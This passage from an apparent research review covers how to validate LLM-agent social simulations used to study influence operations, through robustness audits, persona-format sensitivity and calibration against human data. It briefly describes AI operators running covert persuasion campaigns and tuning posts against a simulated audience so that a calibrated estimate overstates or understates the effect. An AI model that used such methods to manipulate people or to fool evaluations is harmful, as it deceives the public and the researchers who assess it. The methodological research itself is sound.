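Anthis and colleagues consider five remaining problems tractable: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy, humanlike results produced by non-human mechanisms, and poor generalisation to new situations. They recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm. Replacing human participants entirely is much harder, especially in studies that nobody could run on people, such as tests of large-scale government policies. A covert campaign aimed at a whole population would fall into this hardest group. They suggest testing individual components of such studies on people. They also want researchers to publish a simulation's predictions before collecting the human data, which they had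 not yet seen anyone do.

Wu and colleagues would set firmer limits. They argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona" because their training rewards likely text and suppresses unusual responses. If a simulation matches a group's average but varies too little, they would allow claims about the group's broad patterns but urge caution about exact proportions and individual behaviour. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may not support any conclusions about people.

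Mark Granovetter's threshold models, which Wu and colleagues cite, help show why variation matters. Suppose each of 100 users adopts a hashtag once enough other accounts are using it. In one population, the users' thresholds run from 1 to 100 in steps of 1, with an average of 50.5. A single fake account wins over the user whose threshold is 1, those two accounts win over the user whose threshold is 2, and eventually all 100 adopt the hashtag. In a second population, everyone has a threshold of 50.5, so one fake account persuades nobody and the campaign would need 51. If the first population were real and the second were a simulation that matched only its average, the simulation would wrongly show the one-account campaign persuading nobody. Even a broad qualitative claim, such as whether a campaign spreads, can therefore be wrong, and Wu and colleagues accordingly list tipping points among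 the questions that need realistic variation.

Larooij and Törnberg are the most doubtful. Older agent-based models could contribute to social science if they were carefully fitted to real data, or if they were simple enough for readers to see how they produced their results. SimSoM's sharing formula, for instance, fits on one line. Larooij and Törnberg consider language-model agents hard to calibrate and too opaque to explain, and conclude that at present such agents seem to offer neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings. They don't consider validation impossible, and think these simulations may be useful for developing early ideas. All three groups therefore accept exploratory use. The disagreement matters most for studies that claim to predict real effects. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that readers may treat simulators as guides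 to policy when researchers have tested only whether the generated text is plausible.

### Changing the format of a persona

Ye, Cao and colleagues argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that a simulation's conclusions should survive reasonable changes to its design. The paper is the forerunner of the study described in the section on calibration and uses the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The persona always described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, but the team wrote it as a paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

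When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The later paper's figure of 7.7 for DeepSeek is the largest gap between any two formats.)

Ye and colleagues also found that agents generally cooperated more when the instructions called the two choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". Changing how agents saw the game's history, as a table or a narrative and with or without summary statistics, had little effect, and most of those changes moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

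This sensitivity may help explain why published findings conflict. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which language models cooperated again after a betrayal more readily than people do, another in which they never cooperated again, and a third in which they took so much of a shared resource that it ran out. The studies used different games and models, but differences in prompt wording could also have contributed.

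### The echo-chamber simulation

The May paper's other simulation is closer to a test environment for influence operations. It is a version of the 100-agent network from the section on calibration, and its agents have fixed views on whether advanced AI should be regulated. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What changed | Stance assortativity | Share of interactions within a camp |
|---|---|---|
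| Similarity of neighbours' views at the start (low, medium, high) | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Camp holding the best-connected positions | No significant difference | 69.0% (opponents of regulation) to 75.9% (supporters) |
| Feed size, from 5 posts to 10 | From 0.247 to 0.277 | From 54.2% to 56.8% |
| Chance of being active each round, from 0.3 to 0.5 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
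| Memory, from 2 rounds to 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A modest change in the starting network determined whether most interactions stayed within a camp. But assortativity was positive in all three networks, so agents interacted with their own camp more than chance would predict, even when most of their interactions were outside it. Whether the first network contains an echo chamber therefore depends partly on which of these two measures is used.

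Ye and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of sensitivity. Real networks differ in how similar neighbours are, so a result that depends on this similarity may still be sound if researchers limit their claim to the networks where it holds. Using bullet points in a persona doesn't correspond to anything in society, so a result that depends on them reflects how the researchers built the simulation. An audit should therefore label each claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

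The label can also depend on the audit. In their October paper, Ye and colleagues found the reverse of some of these results with GPT-5.2. How often agents were active had a clear effect, while feed size had almost none. The two papers may have used different settings. The May paper cautions that finding no significant effect does not prove robustness. Both papers kept agents' views fixed, so neither tested whether persuasion is robust.

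### Matching the audit to the claim

The May paper sorts claims into three levels. The examples from influence operations in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Example | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | AI operators might coordinate without instructions | The result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model |
| Mechanism | Campaign posts spread because the feed favours popular content | It also survives changes to personas, memory, interaction rules, the platform and the measures |
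| Policy or intervention | Moving suspicious posts down the feed would halve a campaign's effect | The strictest audit, because readers may take the result as a forecast |

The standard of evidence is also higher when the stakes are high or when the simulation places few constraints on what agents do. Both are true of most tests of influence operations.

Every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices. Statistical estimates vary with the random seed, older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions, and human experiments depend on who takes part and how researchers analyse the data. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed ways to deal with this. Social scientists, for example, sometimes run every reasonable version of an analysis and report how much the answer varies. Simulations with language-model agents need an equivalent, particularly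 because so many of their settings are pieces of text. The sensitivity of other methods is therefore not a good reason to avoid testing simulations. Their argument doesn't set a limit on acceptable sensitivity, however, so researchers have to decide that for each claim, preferably before they see the results.

Another objection is cost. The paper lists 13 aspects of a simulation that researchers could vary, one of which is the language model. Testing two alternatives for each of the other 12, one at a time, would require 25 versions, including the original. Running each version 30 times on four models would take 3,000 runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a fairly simple simulation with 100 agents cost $5 per run on a small OpenAI model in June 2025 and $100 on a more capable one, so all 3,000 runs would have cost between $15,000 and $300,000. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating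 on the choices most likely to produce the claimed result and stating which others remain untested.

### Why robustness is not accuracy

A simulation can give the same wrong answer in every version. For example, the stationary GitHub model would show no effect from a campaign however researchers worded it, so this result would pass any test that varied the wording and could still be wrong. DeepSeek's behaviour changed little with the persona format, but that doesn't show that it cooperates as often as people do. Ye and colleagues state that conclusions about human behaviour need separate evidence gathered from people.

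An audit can show that a simulation has a large error, but not that its error is small. If two versions of one persona represent the same people but produce cooperation rates 76 percentage points apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 38 points or more.

Robustness is closer to sufficient when the claim is about AI systems themselves. Researchers who claim that AI operators coordinate without instructions mainly need to show that this happens across different prompts, models and platforms, but they need human data to claim that the campaign persuades people.

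### Correcting a simulation with human data

Many researchers check a language model against human data on some experiments, then trust it on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They consider it useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because a model that succeeds on some tasks may still make systematic errors on others.

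Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in a large set of published experiments, depending on the model. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose a single model had both rates and tested 100 campaign messages, of which 20 really work. It would flag about 16 of the 20 that work and 66 of the 80 that don't. Only about a fifth of the flagged messages would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

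Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration instead. Researchers test some messages on both people and simulated users, measure how far the simulation is off, and correct for it:

corrected estimate = simulated mean over all messages + mean (human − simulated) over the messages tested on people

Suppose a campaign has 1,000 posts, and reading one moves simulated users' opinions by 5.0 points on average. The researchers pick 100 posts at random and test them on human participants, whose opinions move by 1.5 points on average. The simulated average for the same 100 posts is 5.5 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 5.0 + (1.5 − 5.5) = 1.0 point.

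The correction subtracts the 4 points by which the simulation overstated the effect of the tested posts. The corrected estimate is lower than the human average of 1.5 because the tested posts were half a point more persuasive in the simulation than the full set, which suggests that the random draw included stronger posts than usual.

This method gives the right answer on average, however inaccurate the simulation is. Over many random draws, the simulated average for the tested posts would equal the simulated average for all posts, so the two would cancel out and leave the average effect on people. But if the simulation's ratings are unrelated to people's reactions, the half-point adjustment only adds noise. Prediction-powered inference, a more refined version of the method, lets researchers give the simulation less weight. A weight of one half would give an estimate of 1.5 + 0.5 × (5.0 −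 5.5) = 1.25, and a weight of zero would give the human result alone.

In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman reports that adding simulated participants has so far increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even when they greatly outnumbered the people. With unlimited, optimally weighted simulated data, the effective sample grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between simulated and human responses. A 15% gain therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. Individual responses are noisy, so even a very good model may not predict them much better. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a 15% gain would reduce the number of people needed per group from 6,300 to about 5,500.

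### What happens when the campaign adapts

The correction assumes that the simulation's average error is the same for the tested messages as for the full set. Choosing the tested messages at random makes this true on average. If researchers test only the mildest posts for ethical reasons, they measure the simulation's error for mild posts, which may differ from its error for inflammatory ones.

An adaptive campaign breaks this condition even if the original sample was random, because the operators replace their messages after the test. In an invented example, the researchers keep subtracting 4 points while the operators change their posts.

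| Campaign | Simulated effect | Corrected estimate | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Operators keep the posts that work on people | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Operators keep the posts that work on simulated users | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

In the second row, the campaign has found posts that work better on people. The simulation now overstates their effect by only 2 points, so subtracting 4 points makes the estimate too low. In the third row, the operators have selected the posts that the simulation overrates most, so the estimate is too high. An AI operator that practises on a simulated audience could easily cause the error in the third row.

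Researchers can restore the condition by repeatedly testing new random samples of the current posts on people. This is feasible when they run the campaign themselves in a test environment, but harder with a real campaign, because the posts that investigators have found aren't a random sample of all its posts. The correction also treats each message separately, so if the campaign works by making many accounts appear to agree, people in the experiment have to see that apparent agreement too.

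### What a validity statement should contain

A simulation is valid only for a stated use, so its builders could publish a short statement of what they have tested. The example below is for an imaginary simulation.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Estimating the average effect of reading one campaign post |
| Population | UK adults who use X at least once a week |
| Platform | X, with posts shown in a feed |
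| Period | Human experiments from September to November 2026 |
| Campaign type | AI-written posts of up to 50 words about energy policy, from unfamiliar accounts |
| Outcome | Change in agreement with a policy one week later, on a 100-point scale |
| Error tolerance | Simulated effect within 1 point of the human effect |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the language model, prompts, feed or campaign methods change |

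The relevant comparison with people depends on what the simulation is used for and which outcome is being studied. The example claim wouldn't cover reach, resharing or voting. A news-feed experiment that measures likes couldn't support the claim, and neither could a belief-update benchmark that covers only long conversations.

Researchers should check whether a simulation's error is within tolerance by using an equivalence test with a margin set in advance, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends. Finding no significant difference between simulated and human effects isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a large difference. In the usual version of the equivalence test, the simulation passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 1 point, an interval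 from 0.1 to 0.7 would pass, but one from −0.6 to 1.4 would fail even though it includes zero. The margin should also suit the size of the effect. If real posts move opinions by only half a point, a simulation could be wrong by a factor of two and still pass with a 1-point margin.

The statement needs an expiry date because both the simulation and what it simulates can change. A company may update the language model behind the agents, the platform may alter its feed, and users may become more suspicious of AI-written posts. Any of these could change the simulation's error without affecting its match with the old data, so the builders would have to repeat the human comparison before renewing the statement.
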